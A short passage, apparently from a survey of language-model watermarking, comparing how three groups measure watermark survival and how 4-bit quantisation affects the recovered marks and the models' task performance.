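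The published percentages also measure different things. Ding and colleagues count the message bits read correctly, which is about half for an unmarked model. Cheng and colleagues count pairs of answers that agree, and Lu and colleagues count tests that pass a threshold. After quantisation to four bits per weight, Ding and colleagues could still read 87.5% of the message in LLaMA-3, while none of VertMark's pairs agreed in the text-generation models. But quantisation barely affected LLaMA-3's performance, whereas the financial and legal models marked with VertMark scored zero on their own tasks.
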